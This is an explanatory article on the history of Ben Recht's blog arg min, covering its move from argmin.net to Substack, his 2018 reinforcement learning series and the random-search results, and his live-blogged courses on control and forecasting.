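# arg min: the history of Ben Recht's blog from argmin.net to Substack

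## What is arg min, and how did it move from argmin.net to Substack?

arg min is the blog of Ben Recht, a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley. Recht works on optimization (finding the choice that costs least or pays most), on control theory (steering a system that changes over time, usually with feedback from measurements) and on machine learning. The blog covers all three, with a good deal of statistics, history of science and grumbling about academia mixed in. It has had two forms. The first was a self-hosted site of occasional technical essays, online by the middle of 2016. The second, which began on 1 July 2023, is a free newsletter on Substack, a platform that emails each new post to subscribers and also puts it on the web.

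The name comes from mathematical notation. For a function f, min f is the smallest value that f takes, and arg min f is the input at which f takes it. If f(x) = (x − 3)², the minimum is 0 and the arg min is 3. Adding 7 to the function raises the minimum to 7 but leaves the arg min at 3. Strictly speaking, the arg min is a set, because a function can reach its lowest value at several inputs. For example, (x² − 1)² is zero at both 1 and −1. The set can also be empty, as it is for eˣ, which gets arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it.

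Someone making a decision usually wants the arg min more than the min. A van driver who wants to save fuel needs to know which route uses the least, more than how much fuel that route uses. In machine learning, x is the long list of adjustable numbers inside a model, f(x) is the model's error on its training examples, and the trained model is roughly the arg min.

Recht's tagline plays on this. It begins "a blog of minimum value" and then gives the subject as "the history, foundations, and validity of 'optimally' automated decision making", according to a June 2026 page on Reletter, a newsletter directory. The quotation marks around "optimally" are Recht's, and a fair amount of the newsletter is about why he uses them.

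Recht, who later filled a newsletter with doubts about machine learning, had earlier helped develop a well-known method in the field. At the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), one of the main annual meetings in machine learning, he and Ali Rahimi won the test of time award for an earlier paper, "Random Features for Large-scale Kernel Machines". Windows on Theory (2018), a blog on theoretical computer science, covered the award and Rahimi's acceptance speech. Kernel machines make predictions by comparing training examples with one another. With 100,000 examples there are about five billion pairs to compare, which takes a lot of computation. Rahimi and Recht instead described each example by a modest number of randomly chosen features, picked to approximately reproduce the comparisons, so that a much faster linear method could do nearly the same job.

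### The site on GitHub

Recht was blogging about optimization by March 2016, when he wrote a guest post about saddle points for another blog in the field. The topic is closely related to the name arg min.

The standard way to hunt for an arg min is gradient descent: from wherever you stand, take a small step in the direction in which f falls fastest, and repeat. The method stops moving where the slope is zero, and such a place need not be a minimum. At a saddle point f curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, like a mountain pass. By the mid-2010s some researchers were blaming saddle points for the difficulty of training neural networks. Recht (2016), in *What's so hard about optimizing deep networks?*, a set of slides for that June's International Conference on Machine Learning, quoted an abstract to that effect and then answered it with a small calculation. Take the function

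$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i x_i^2 .$$

Its slope in coordinate i is $a_i x_i$, so one step of gradient descent with step size t multiplies that coordinate by $1 - t a_i$. After k steps,

$$x_i^{(k)} = (1 - t a_i)^k \, x_i^{(0)} .$$

If t is small enough that $t|a_i| < 1$ for every i, the multiplier is between 0 and 1 when $a_i$ is positive, and the coordinate shrinks towards zero. When $a_i$ is negative, the multiplier is greater than 1 and the coordinate grows exponentially. With $a_i = -1$ and $t = 0.1$, a starting point a thousandth of a unit off the saddle is nearly 14 units away after a hundred steps. You end up at the saddle only if that coordinate starts at exactly zero, which has probability zero for a random starting point.

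Recht, Jason Lee, Max Simchowitz and Michael Jordan had proved a general version, for functions whose saddle points all curve downwards in at least one direction. The proof puts no limit on how many steps the escape takes, so a saddle could still slow the method down a lot. In the guest post, Recht said he and his co-authors were sure that some version of the result was already known, and asked readers to send them an earlier proof if they could find one. He treats readers of the newsletter in much the same way.

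The June 2016 slides cite argmin.net, so Recht's own site was online by then. That is the earliest firm date for the site, and the guest post appeared three months earlier.

Recht hosted the site on GitHub, a code storage service for programmers that also hosts simple websites. He built the pages with Jekyll, a program that turns a folder of text files into a website. This set-up is common among technical academics. It costs almost nothing, displays equations well, and lets the author keep all the files. It has no mailing list or comments unless the owner adds other services, so readers have to remember to come back.

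*An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, the best-known work on argmin.net, is the kind of writing people look up more than once. Recht's 2018 series covers methods that learn which actions to take from the rewards that earlier actions brought. It has fourteen numbered parts, a bonus post, and a table of contents that describes most of the parts in a line or so. The table of contents looks more like the front matter of a short textbook than like a blog, and Recht calls the series a survey.

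### The move

The starting date of 1 July 2023 comes from *Two Years of Substacking* (Recht, 2025), which marked the newsletter's second anniversary on 1 July 2025. Reletter's less precise "3 years ago", from June 2026, is consistent with this. Recht called his first year on the platform experimental and the second "decidedly more routine". The experiments included live-blogging a course, or publishing posts on its lectures while it was running, which he first did with his graduate machine learning class in 2023.

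Recht doesn't explain why he moved in either of the two July 2025 posts in which he looks back over the blog. He may have moved because he wanted to publish several times a week. Substack handles the mailing list and the comments, which are more useful to a frequent writer than to someone who posts a long essay now and then. This is a guess based on the platform's features, and using Substack may instead have led him to post more often.

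Three weeks after the anniversary, Recht (2025) gave readers a tour of his archives in *Digging in the Crates*. Argmin.net now leads to the newsletter, but the old posts are all still online at archives.argmin.net, with the Jekyll site intact. Readers can find one by putting "archives." in front of its old address. A copy of the reinforcement learning contents page is also at benjamin-recht.github.io, the address GitHub gave the site.

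The old essays all survived the move, but they became harder to find. The plain argmin.net address in the 2016 slides now leads to a newsletter that started seven years after the talk. Recht complained that Google "refuses to reindex" the old posts, though people still write to him asking for them. He wanted a link to the archive near the top of the front page but couldn't get Substack's software to put it there, so readers have to scroll down for it or find it on the "About" page "that no one visits". People who read the blog by email or in the Substack app may never see the front page.

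Posts on the newsletter are also hard to find because they appear in date order, so Recht has added tabs along the top of the site. One leads to the course posts, with a page for each course. Others lead to posts grouped by theme, including an index of those on the psychologist Paul Meehl. In July 2025 he tried to group that summer's posts by theme too, but decided that no theme was coherent enough for its own page.

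### Two formats

On the old site, Recht posted whenever he had something ready, at any length and with as many equations as he liked. He writes the newsletter according to rules, and on its second anniversary he listed nine of them, only half joking, and said he had never written them down before. He spends the first hour of each working day blogging. He aims for 1,000 words and publishes if he reaches them; otherwise, he tries to finish the next day. He aims for two posts a week and never publishes more than four. Posts go out at 14:00 GMT, which is 7 a.m. in Berkeley for most of the year. Each has a banner at the top and a subscribe button at the bottom, and he tells himself not to overthink the titles. He has a separate set of rules for courses.

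He says he finds the rules freeing because they leave him enough room to make something, but not so many options that he gets stuck. They seem to work only for blog posts. He tried using the same morning hour for other writing projects and reported that it hadn't helped, since a blog post was "fundamentally different from the more archival writing".

The change of format affects mathematics most. One of Recht's rules, taken from the physicist Stephen Hawking, is that every equation halves the readership. Another is to make each equation separately in LaTeXit, a small Mac program that typesets a formula and exports it as an image, at a font size of 14 points.

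Recht still writes technical posts, though. He wrote that some get very technical, and that some of his readers enjoy those while others don't want the math. He considered splitting the blog into several newsletters but decided against it, partly because it seemed like a lot of unnecessary work and partly because he assumed people were already tired of subscribing to things. Another possibility was to put a warning at the top of the harder posts. For the time being, he hoped subscribers would close whatever was too technical for them. Emailing every post to the whole list made this more of a problem than it had been on the old site, where people who opened part four of a series on control had presumably come for the math.

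Readers can reply by email or comment under a post, and Recht says he reads everything they send, even if he doesn't always reply. He also sets a lower bar for what he publishes. He calls the blog "a public repository of first drafts" and doesn't regard any of its arguments as definitive, so a post may not be his settled view. The blog is free to read, and in June 2026 Reletter listed only free issues.

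Recht posts about two and a half issues a week on average. Reletter counted 395 issues as of 18 June 2026, when the newsletter was 1,083 days old, though the same page wrongly labels it "daily". The average is consistent with Recht's rules, a little above his target of two a week and well below his ceiling of four.

His pace has also varied a lot. The three most recent issues on that June 2026 page were 7, 16 and 20 days old, and the two before them were about a month old, so he was then publishing closer to once a week. He had published more often the summer before. On 22 July 2025, Recht listed about twenty posts as that summer's work, which is near his usual two a week if the summer starts when Berkeley's spring term ends in mid-May. He then stopped posting for two weeks to travel.

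Not every issue is an essay. Of the five on the June 2026 page, one is a calendar of events for Recht's book *The Irrational Decision*, and another sketches a syllabus for a course on engineering architecture that he realized he could have taught. But if most issues come close to his 1,000-word target, he has written roughly 400,000 words in three years, nearly all of them in the first hour of the working day.

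## What did the early essays argue, and how did they feed his research?

The 2017 award speech is also an arg min post. *Random Feature Methods in Machine Learning* (2021), an online reading list, includes it under the title "Reflections on Random Kitchen Sinks", dated 5 December 2017. The "kitchen sinks" are the random features that won the pair their award.

Rahimi gave the speech, and he and Recht used it to complain that their own field, machine learning, had become alchemy. By this they meant a collection of tricks that work well but that hardly anyone understands. The technology news site Synced (2017) quoted Rahimi's worry that systems built this way were starting to govern healthcare and could influence elections.

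Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that we should expect methods to work before theory can explain them, since the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the attitude was dangerous. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training them would converge, even though it did in practice. He compared sticking to methods that come with a theory to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

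Rahimi said in *Response to Yann LeCun* that the problem was mostly one of teaching. Newcomers see entire models working but get no small pieces to learn from, so he was asking for "simple experiments, simple theorems". Recht (2017) similarly explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, posted on 11 December, that he and Rahimi had mainly used "rigour" to mean better experiments, like the controlled ones physicists run, and not more mathematics. He said the "rigor police" in the speech were meant as an inner voice, and admitted that the phrase had backfired.

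The addendum also corrects the speech. One of the speech's examples of fragile training, in which a tiny change in rounding wrecked the result, turned out to be a software bug. The rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, and the program then divided by zero. Recht reported the bug himself within a week. He kept two other examples in which adding numbers in a different order changed the result of training.

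By this point the two sides were closer than the insults suggest. LeCun wanted more understanding, and Recht and Rahimi agreed that alchemy gets results, but they still disagreed about whether simple cases are a good place to look for understanding. Windows on Theory took a middle position, agreeing with LeCun about practical goals but arguing that someone who wants understanding can sensibly start with simple cases. The argument has continued, with Kolter (2024) offering "a lukewarm defense of alchemy" in *Is this really science?*, a keynote talk at a NeurIPS workshop.

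### Starting with linear problems

In an article that Bownds (2018) excerpted, Recht praised physicists for reducing a hard problem to a toy one. His next big project on the blog, *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, applies that approach to a whole field, deliberately starting with a simple problem. The series was under way by early February 2018.

In *Make It Happen*, the first part, Recht gave two reasons for writing the series. Press releases were crediting reinforcement learning with successes from Go to data-center cooling, and he wanted to separate what was promising from what was hype. He also wanted more people to work on the subject, because software that acts on the world can do more damage than software that only summarizes or predicts.

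The second part, *Total Control*, recasts the subject as control theory with part of the system unknown. Recht used the example of raising a quadrotor drone from one metre to two. If you know how propeller speed turns into force, Newton's laws give you the rest of the model and a standard solver finds the inputs. If you don't, you can run experiments, fit a model and solve the problem as before (the model-based approach). Or you can skip the model and keep adjusting the inputs to get more reward (the model-free approach). Recht was surprised by how little anyone knew about the number of trials each approach needs.

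To compare them, he used what he called the Linearization Principle, which is roughly that if a learning algorithm does crazy things on linear models, it will do crazy things on complicated nonlinear ones too (Recht, 2018, *The Linearization Principle*). A method can fail this test but never conclusively pass it. He compared it to logic puzzles, where a program that supposedly solves hard puzzles but fails on easy ones is suspicious.

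He had already used the principle on Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. He and his colleagues had found that neural networks trained with Adam made more errors on new data than those trained with ordinary gradient descent. To find out why, they built linear problems with more parameters than data points. On some of these, gradient descent predicted new data perfectly, while Adam did no better than guessing.

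For reinforcement learning, the linear test case is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, which Recht introduced in *The Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018). The system moves according to

$$x' = Ax + Bu + e .$$

Here x is a list of numbers describing the current state (say, position and velocity), u is the control input, e is random noise and x′ is the state one step later. The matrix A describes how the system moves if left alone, and B how the input pushes it. Each step costs

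$$x^{T}Qx + u^{T}Ru ,$$

where the engineer chooses Q to set the price of being away from the target and R to set the price of effort.

If you know A and B, the best long-run controller is u = −Kx. You find K together with a helper matrix M by solving

$$(R + B^{T}MB)\,K = B^{T}MA, \qquad M = Q + A^{T}M\,(A - BK) .$$

With a single state and A, B, Q and R all equal to 1, the first equation gives K = M/(1 + M). Substituting that into the second gives M² = M + 1, so M is about 1.618 and K is about 0.618. The controller removes about 62% of the error at each step, because removing all of it at once would take too much effort.

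Recht gave his fullest defence of LQR in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the survey paper that grew out of the series. He pointed out that engineers go to great lengths to make real systems respond almost linearly. Noise raises the cost of an LQR problem by a fixed amount without changing the best controller, and new instances are easy to make up. Because the best possible cost can be calculated when A and B are known, researchers can hide them from a learning algorithm and measure exactly how far it falls short of that optimum. They can't do this for a simulated robot, because nobody knows its best possible score.

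### Policy gradient by hand

Recht's main target was policy gradient, one of the standard model-free methods. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, with adjustable parameters θ. Policy gradient makes the rule random, tries it out, and shifts θ so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In the simplest case there is a single action u, drawn from a distribution p(u; θ), and each update is

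$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R(u)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(u;\theta) ,$$

where R(u) is the reward and α the step size. The justification takes one line:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(u)] = \int R(u)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p(u;\theta)}{p(u;\theta)}\; p(u;\theta)\,du = \mathbb{E}\big[R(u)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(u;\theta)\big] .$$

So on average the update points uphill. But the right-hand side contains only the value of R, not its slope. With many time steps, the equations of motion also drop out, because they don't depend on θ. This is why the method works on practically anything you can simulate. It is also why Recht, in *The Policy of Truth* (2018), called it random search "dressed up in mathematical symbols and lingo".

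Suppose, for example, that the reward is R(u) = −(u − 3)², so the best setting is 3, and the current setting is 0. Trying +1 and −1 gives rewards of −4 and −16. Multiplying each reward by the direction of its trial gives −4 and +16, and their average is 6, which equals the slope of R at 0. But the first trial alone gives an estimate of −4, which would move the setting left, away from 3, even though +1 was the better of the two.

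Subtracting a million from every reward doesn't change which settings are best, but the two products become −1,000,004 and +1,000,016. Their average is still 6, but it now comes from two large numbers that nearly cancel, so a method that draws its trials at random will need a huge number of them to find it. Recht used the same offset and put the slowdown at a factor of a million. The standard remedy is to subtract the average reward first. In the example the average is −10, the adjusted rewards are +6 and −6, and both trials then give exactly 6. Real problems don't work out this exactly, and the noise grows with the size of the problem. In Recht's version with d settings instead of one, part of the noise grows as d^1.5, so four times as many settings can mean eight times the noise.

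Recht called policy gradient and its relatives "legitimately bad algorithms". He predicted that wherever policy gradient succeeds, a much simpler and more robust algorithm will do at least as well.

Three weeks later he had to soften this a little. A reader, Pavel Christof, had emailed him to say that policy gradient works much better if you replace plain gradient descent with Adam, which had come off badly in part three. Recht tried it and reported in part eight, *Updates on Policy Gradients* (2018), that Christof was "totally right".

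### Random search learns to walk

A sceptic could still object that LQR is too easy to tell us much about harder problems, so in part nine, published on 20 March 2018, Recht (2018) turned to the simulated walking robots on which researchers were then comparing their methods. His students Horia Mania and Aurelia Guy started with the code for simple random search from his earlier posts, and the work led to a research paper with the same date as part nine.

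Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, tested random search on six bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, from a simple swimmer to a humanoid. Their policies were linear, so they chose each action by multiplying the readings of the body's state by a matrix, with no neural network. In each round they drew random changes to the matrix and tested each one both added and subtracted, like the trials at +1 and −1 above. They then moved the matrix along each change in proportion to the difference between its two rewards.

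They also scaled the steps by the spread of recent rewards, put all the state readings on a common scale, and ignored the least promising directions. The humanoid didn't learn at all until they rescaled the readings.

The table shows how many simulated runs each method needed to reach a target score, averaged over three random seeds (a seed fixes the random draws in an experiment). For each body, it compares the best version of random search with the better of two established methods, natural policy gradient and TRPO, whose numbers come from earlier work.

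| Body | Random search | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 100 | 1,450 |
| Hopper | 1,973 | 8,640 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,707 | 4,250 |
| Walker | 24,000 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 20,800 | 30,000 |
| Humanoid | 142,600 | about 130,000 |

Random search won on four bodies and lost on two. It also needed less computation. Training the humanoid to a score of 6,000 typically took 21 minutes on a 48-processor machine, or about 16 hours of processor time, compared with 240 hours for a neural-network version of random search from OpenAI. The best humanoid scored 11,600, then the highest score in the literature.

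In the blog post, Recht wrote that random search "outperforms all other methods" on these tasks, which is more than the paper supports. For example, after ten million simulator steps on the half-cheetah task, soft actor-critic, a newer method, scored about 11,500 and random search scored 5,024.

He concluded that the tests were easy, not that random search was brilliant. The humanoid earned 5 points for every time step it stayed upright, so it could collect about 5,000 points in a full run by standing still. Some earlier work had counted 5,280 as success. Several of the successful humanoids hopped on one leg or walked backwards. MuJoCo also smooths over the moment when a foot hits the ground, which is much of what makes real walking hard.

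The number of random seeds also mattered. Researchers commonly reported results from three to ten seeds, but random search was fast enough for Mania and colleagues to run a hundred. It succeeded about 70% of the time on most of the bodies but only 20% on the walker. They also asked why nobody counted the runs spent tuning an algorithm before its official test. Their own third refinement had improved the scores considerably, and they gave this as an example of how easily tuning can make a method look better than it is.

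According to the reviews that NIPS (2018) released, one referee thought that plain random search would have made the case, but that tweaking it for particular tasks weakened the argument, since complicated learning methods are appealing because they are general. That's a fair objection, although two of the refinements drew on practices already common in deep reinforcement learning. Another referee called the results "startling", and the conference accepted the paper. The published version, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018), put more weight on the warning that the usual tests give overly optimistic results.

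### From the posts to the survey

Recht finished the first version of *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* in June 2018 and revised it that November. He wrote in the acknowledgements that he had distilled it from the blog series, and he thanked people on Twitter for arguing with him. The derivation of policy gradient and the account of the walking robots follow the posts closely, in places almost word for word. The title of the last post, "Towards Actionable Intelligence", became the heading of the closing section. The paper has no separate section for two posts on PID control, the standard feedback method in industry.

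He toned down the language a lot in the survey, where he describes policy gradient as noisy and needing a lot of data, but too easy to program to dismiss. The survey also contains an odd slip. He asks whether random search does worse on harder problems and answers "yes", where the blog had "No", but the results that follow support the blog.

The survey also compares model fitting with policy gradient, the comparison the series had been building towards. The first test was to push a weight to a target and stop it there. Fitting a model to a single ten-step run gave a nearly perfect controller. Policy gradient needed thousands of times as much data, even when it used Adam and subtracted the average reward.

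The second test imitated a data center with three heat sources, each of which warms up by about 1% per step if nobody cools it. If a fitted model puts that figure slightly below zero, the controller concludes that the source will cool by itself and neglects it, and the real temperature runs away. This happened often when Recht trusted the fitted model completely. The safer method, which he and his colleagues called Coarse-ID control, also estimates how wrong the model might be and picks a controller that works for every system within that margin. For LQR they proved that the extra cost, relative to the best possible, shrinks roughly as

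$$\sqrt{\frac{d+p}{T}} ,$$

with d state variables, p inputs and T observations, so four times the data halves it.

Coarse-ID control came from a 2017 paper that predates the series, so the blog drew on his research as well as contributing to it. Recht had first tried to make sense of the subject in a course he taught that spring. Two chapters of *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), his textbook with Moritz Hardt, overlap heavily with the survey.

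### The reply, and what happened next

Some people inside the field shared Recht's complaints. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018), a researcher who used these methods in robotics, noted that one of the best Atari programs of the time needed about 83 hours of play to reach human level on a typical game. People pick up most of those games in minutes. But Irpan believed the methods could work and wanted more people to join the field.

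The most useful reply to the random-search result was *Exploration in Action Space*, in which Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2018) agreed that the result had merit and asked when it should hold. Random search varies the policy's parameters, while policy gradient varies the actions and uses the known link between actions and parameters. So random search should do better when the policy has few parameters compared with the number of action choices in a run (the number of steps times the number of controls). The simulated walker has 6 controls and runs for 1,000 steps, so each run has 6,000 choices. A linear policy for it has only 102 parameters (6 controls times 17 state readings), so the walking tests suited random search very well.

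They then built a case in which policy gradient clearly beat random search. They treated recognizing handwritten digits as a one-step game, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and used a neural network with 21,840 parameters. In an LQR problem with 100 state variables and one control, policy gradient did better in runs of up to 40 steps. In theory, random search should have pulled ahead at about 100 steps, but in the experiment it did so only at 160, so their rule is only approximate. It still explains why Recht's linear policies were a poor guide to large neural networks.

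In 2018 Mania and colleagues wrote that model-free methods had not yet successfully controlled physical systems outside research demos. By 2025 the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems* had published a 36-page survey of real-world successes of deep reinforcement learning in robotics, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) cites it. In *Lecture 19* of a physics course, Münchmeyer (2025) listed string theory, experiment design and "reasoning" among the uses of reinforcement learning. Reasoning here probably refers to training language models to work through problems. Those models have billions of parameters, so Vemula and colleagues' argument would tend to favour policy gradient over random search.

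Jamieson, a former member of Recht's research group, told students at the University of Washington in spring 2026 that most deep reinforcement learning uses policy gradient. The theory has improved too. Jamieson's lecture covered conditions under which a version of policy gradient is guaranteed to reach the best policy, sometimes at a speed that doesn't depend on the size of the problem. These results usually measure speed in update steps rather than trials, so they don't remove the noise that Recht complained about. Still, his prediction that something much simpler would always do as well has held up poorly, at least as a guide to what people would use.

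Recht's explanation of policy gradients has lasted better. In *Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL*, Damek teaches the method by removing the dynamics and considering a single choice, and credits Recht's 2018 post with a similar approach.

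## How does Recht blog a course while it runs?

In the newsletter's course series, Recht writes posts to accompany each lecture during the term, following the order of the lectures. He has done this for at least three of his own courses, and for one that another professor had taught more than thirty years earlier. He also wrote his 2018 reinforcement learning series while teaching the subject, but he arranged those posts as a survey that readers could follow without knowing there was a class.

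| When Recht blogged it | Course | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Graduate machine learning | Learning to predict from examples |
| Spring and summer 2024 | Paul Meehl's Philosophical Psychology, from 1989 | How scientists test theories |
| Autumn 2024 | Convex optimization | Optimization problems that computers can reliably solve |
| Spring 2026 | Feedback, Learning, and Adaptation | Control theory and its links to machine learning |

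For machine learning, Recht already had the textbook he wrote with Hardt, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. *Course Content*, the reading list for a class at New York University, also includes it, alongside three standard texts.

*EE A227BT* (Kadambi, 2024), a set of notes from auditing the convex optimization class, records some of what Recht said in lectures that a textbook leaves out. A convex problem is shaped like a single bowl, so a point with no lower point nearby is the lowest of all. Recht told the class that he could turn any problem into a convex one, but couldn't always solve the result. One way is to choose a probability for every possible x, rather than a single best x, to minimize the average value of the objective. This average is linear in the probabilities, so the new problem is convex. But if x has 100 coordinates with ten possible values each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ probabilities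 to choose.

Recht also warned the students that eigenvalue software can return a tiny negative number where the theory rules one out, and told them to have their code treat it as zero. Kadambi missed two lectures and was unsure about some steps in the others, which is a good reason for the lecturer to write things down as well.

### Before and after class

The spring 2026 seminar met on Mondays. Recht starts each post with the lecture number and a link to the table of contents. The rest of the post depends on whether he writes it before or after the class.

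Recht wrote his 23 February post before class. *Maximum Principles* (Recht, 2026) is a primer on optimal control, in which an engineer writes down a model of the system and a cost function, and a computer finds the actions that minimize it. The classic method is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. If the shortest route from A to B goes through Albuquerque, its last part is also the shortest route from Albuquerque to B. Dynamic programming gives an exact solution to LQR, the linear problem Recht had used as his test case in 2018, and it works when there are only a few states and actions. For everything else, he wrote, it is "effectively not implementable". He ended with questions for the next class, such as what to do when the model is wrong or the state can't be measured, and answered in advance that "we get stuck".

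He explained how a week later, again on the morning of the class, in *At least it's an ethos?* (Recht, 2026). (Both posts are labelled Lecture 4, either by mistake or because the topic took two Mondays.) LQR seems to tolerate errors in the model. In the one-variable example from the previous section, the controller removes about 62% of the error at each step. If the motor is three times as strong as modelled, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 3 × 0.618, or about −0.85, so the system overshoots every time but still settles.

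This safety margin depends on measuring the state exactly. In 1978, the control theorist John Doyle showed that the margin can be arbitrarily small when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy readings. The whole abstract of his paper on guaranteed margins is "There are none." More complicated versions of optimal control are usually too hard to solve exactly. So Recht concluded that both the AI researchers who treat optimization as a universal way to make decisions and the engineers who use it more modestly are stuck with LQR, which he thought was "a funny place to lay the foundation of an engineering philosophy".

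Recht was therefore introducing a subject and arguing against it at the same time, which few textbooks would do. He also said he wasn't sure Berkeley had ever taught robust control, in which engineers design for errors in the model from the start, and he invited colleagues to correct him.

Subscribers did miss some of the class material, however. Recht gave them only the conclusion of Doyle's example, which he said the class would work through that day. In April, he mentioned that he had introduced the class to the structured singular value, a tool for finding how much error a system with many inputs and outputs can tolerate. He told readers that it matters because testing the errors one at a time can make an unstable system look safe, but he didn't define it.

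That April post, *Reticulating Splines* (Recht, 2026), came out on a Wednesday, two days after the class, so Recht could use what had happened there. It was about simulators, which engineers use to train robots before deploying them. A student, Spencer Schutz, had presented a paper on self-driving cars in which a crude model of the car did as well as a more accurate one. Recht used the paper to show that more detail doesn't always help, but he warned that a model has to be perfect in a few places and that you usually can't tell in advance which ones.

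A footnote gives one reason why this is hard. An expensive robot always runs with its low-level controllers switched on, so engineers only ever see the robot and the controllers together. In the simplest case the robot follows x′ = ax + bu and the controller sets u = kx, so

$$x' = (a + bk)\,x .$$

You can learn only the sum a + bk from the data. Suppose k = −0.5. A robot with a = 1 and b = 1 halves its error at each step, and so does one with a = 1.5 and b = 2. You can't tell them apart, however much data you collect this way. If you switch the controller off, though, the first robot's error stays where it is and the second's grows by half at every step.

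In his spring posts, Recht credits this student, several colleagues and a number of papers, but no commenters. The response to the seminar that he wrote about came from people in the room. Readers have changed his mind before. In 2018, he revised his verdict on policy gradient because of an email.

### Forecasting by bookkeeping

On Monday 6 April, Recht told the class that you can make excellent forecasts without knowing anything about the subject, and he got a lot of puzzled looks. That Friday he set out the argument in *Calibrated Games* (Recht, 2026), one of the more mathematical posts of the term.

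Recht treats forecasting as a game. In round t, the forecaster sees information x_t and announces a probability p_t. Then the outcome y_t arrives, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A judge can only score the forecasts afterwards. One judge might want the average forecast to match how often the event happened. Another might want calibration, meaning that events given a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. A third might want the forecasts to be right on average for each basketball player separately.

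Recht's point is that these are all the same demand. Each judge picks a test function f and wants the following average to be close to zero:

$$E_f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x_t,p_t)\,(y_t - p_t) .$$

If f is always 1, this compares the average outcome with the average forecast. If f is 1 when the forecast is 60% and 0 otherwise, it checks calibration at 60%.

The first of these tests is easy to pass. Keep a running total S of outcomes minus forecasts. When S is zero or more, forecast 1, and when it is negative, forecast 0. Then S(y − p) is never positive, so

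$$(S + y - p)^2 = S^2 + 2S(y-p) + (y-p)^2 \le S^2 + 1 .$$

After T rounds S² is at most T, which means that the average error is at most 1/√T, whatever happens.

Suppose a player repeatedly makes three free throws and then misses one. After the first four throws, the rule repeatedly forecasts 0, 1, 1, 1 while the outcomes are 1, 1, 1, 0. The average forecast is 75%, the same as the player's success rate. But half the forecasts are wrong, while someone who always predicted a success would be wrong only a quarter of the time.

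A sensible judge would therefore use more tests, and the same trick still works. Keep a running total S_f for each test and look at

$$G(p) = \sum_f S_f\, f(x_t,p) .$$

If G(1) is zero or more, the forecast is 1. If G(0) is zero or less, the forecast is 0. Otherwise G is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so if it is continuous it crosses zero between them, and you can find that point by repeatedly halving the interval. With k tests whose values lie between −1 and 1, every average error is then at most √(k/T). Tests with sharp edges, like the one for forecasts of exactly 60%, need a little extra work. Recht left such details to a tutorial he had written with Juan Carlos Perdomo, "In Defense of Defensive Forecasting".

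He concluded that a forecaster like this will do well at fantasy sports, weather and elections, as long as the judge announces the tests in advance. The formula suggests that there also have to be many rounds. A century has 25 US presidential elections, and for a single test 1/√25 is 0.2, so the guarantee allows the average forecast to be off by 20 percentage points, which is too much to be useful. The method is better suited to daily weather.

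Recht thought the students were right to be puzzled, since it did look like a card trick. He and Perdomo had written the tutorial almost a year earlier, and Recht had introduced it to subscribers in three posts in the summer of 2025. He had never taught it before that week, but he was already committed to a whole course on the subject, "Forecasting: WTF?", in autumn 2026, which could draw on the tutorial, his posts and this trial lecture.

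### Drafting a syllabus in public

Two weeks later Recht taught a lecture he wasn't happy with. It covered architecture, which is how engineers divide a complicated system into layers that different people can work on separately. His main example in *Freedom From Choice* (Recht, 2026) was the internet. Every application sends its data using one shared set of rules, the Internet Protocol, and every physical network carries data that follows those rules. Without a shared protocol, engineers would need up to 1,000 separate connections to link 50 applications to 20 kinds of network, but with one they need 70. Recht borrows the biologists' phrase "constraints that deconstrain" for rules like these, which everyone has to obey but which leave people freer to invent new applications and networks.

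Recht admitted that in class he had to "entirely gloss over all the details", and the post is thin in the same places. It covers the internet in one paragraph, then moves on to chip design, biology, company organization charts and the Apollo program. This is a drawback of tying posts to lectures. When Recht runs short of time in class, subscribers tend to get the short version too.

But the next day, in *Engineering Architecture* (Recht, 2026), he wrote that the subject deserved a class of its own, and that in hindsight it should have been this one. He had suspected as much in December but couldn't work out a syllabus. Now he drafted one that began with the patterns that hardware, software and networks share, then moved down to power grids and transport. Next came robotics, where engineers have mostly settled on three levels (low-level control, sensing and navigation in the middle, and planning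 on top). He also wanted to cover biology, the organization of companies, and Cold War writing on complex systems by Norbert Wiener, Herbert Simon and others.

Recht said he had no good references yet for power grids or transport, and he asked readers to suggest topics and books in the comments. Reletter later showed the figures 30 and 8 next to the post, apparently likes and comments, so he probably got a few suggestions. There was no hurry, since he was already due to teach forecasting in the autumn and probability the following spring.

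He had also shifted his view of biology overnight. On Wednesday he doubted that looking for patterns in biology teaches us much about technology, and said he would rather look at management. On Thursday he put two biologists on the reading list and wrote that "we do learn a lot by reflecting our technology onto biological systems". You can just about reconcile the two statements, but he was clearly still making up his mind. A single course post may not be Recht's settled view, so it helps to check the next one before quoting it.

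### Someone else's lectures

In 2024 Recht tried live-blogging a course that someone else had taught. It was Philosophical Psychology, the last course Paul Meehl gave at the University of Minnesota, which the university filmed in 1989. Meehl was a psychologist, a practising psychoanalyst and a co-founder of the university's center for the philosophy of science. Hardt told Recht about the videos, and Recht listened to them like a podcast while using a rowing machine. A reader copied Recht's introduction to the series into *Paul Meehl's Philosophical Psychology*, a thread on the discussion site Tildes. In the introduction, Recht said that he wanted to write down his thoughts, that the blog would force him to do it, and that the experiment would run for "the next few weeks". That spring he also taught a seminar on automated decision making with the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta.

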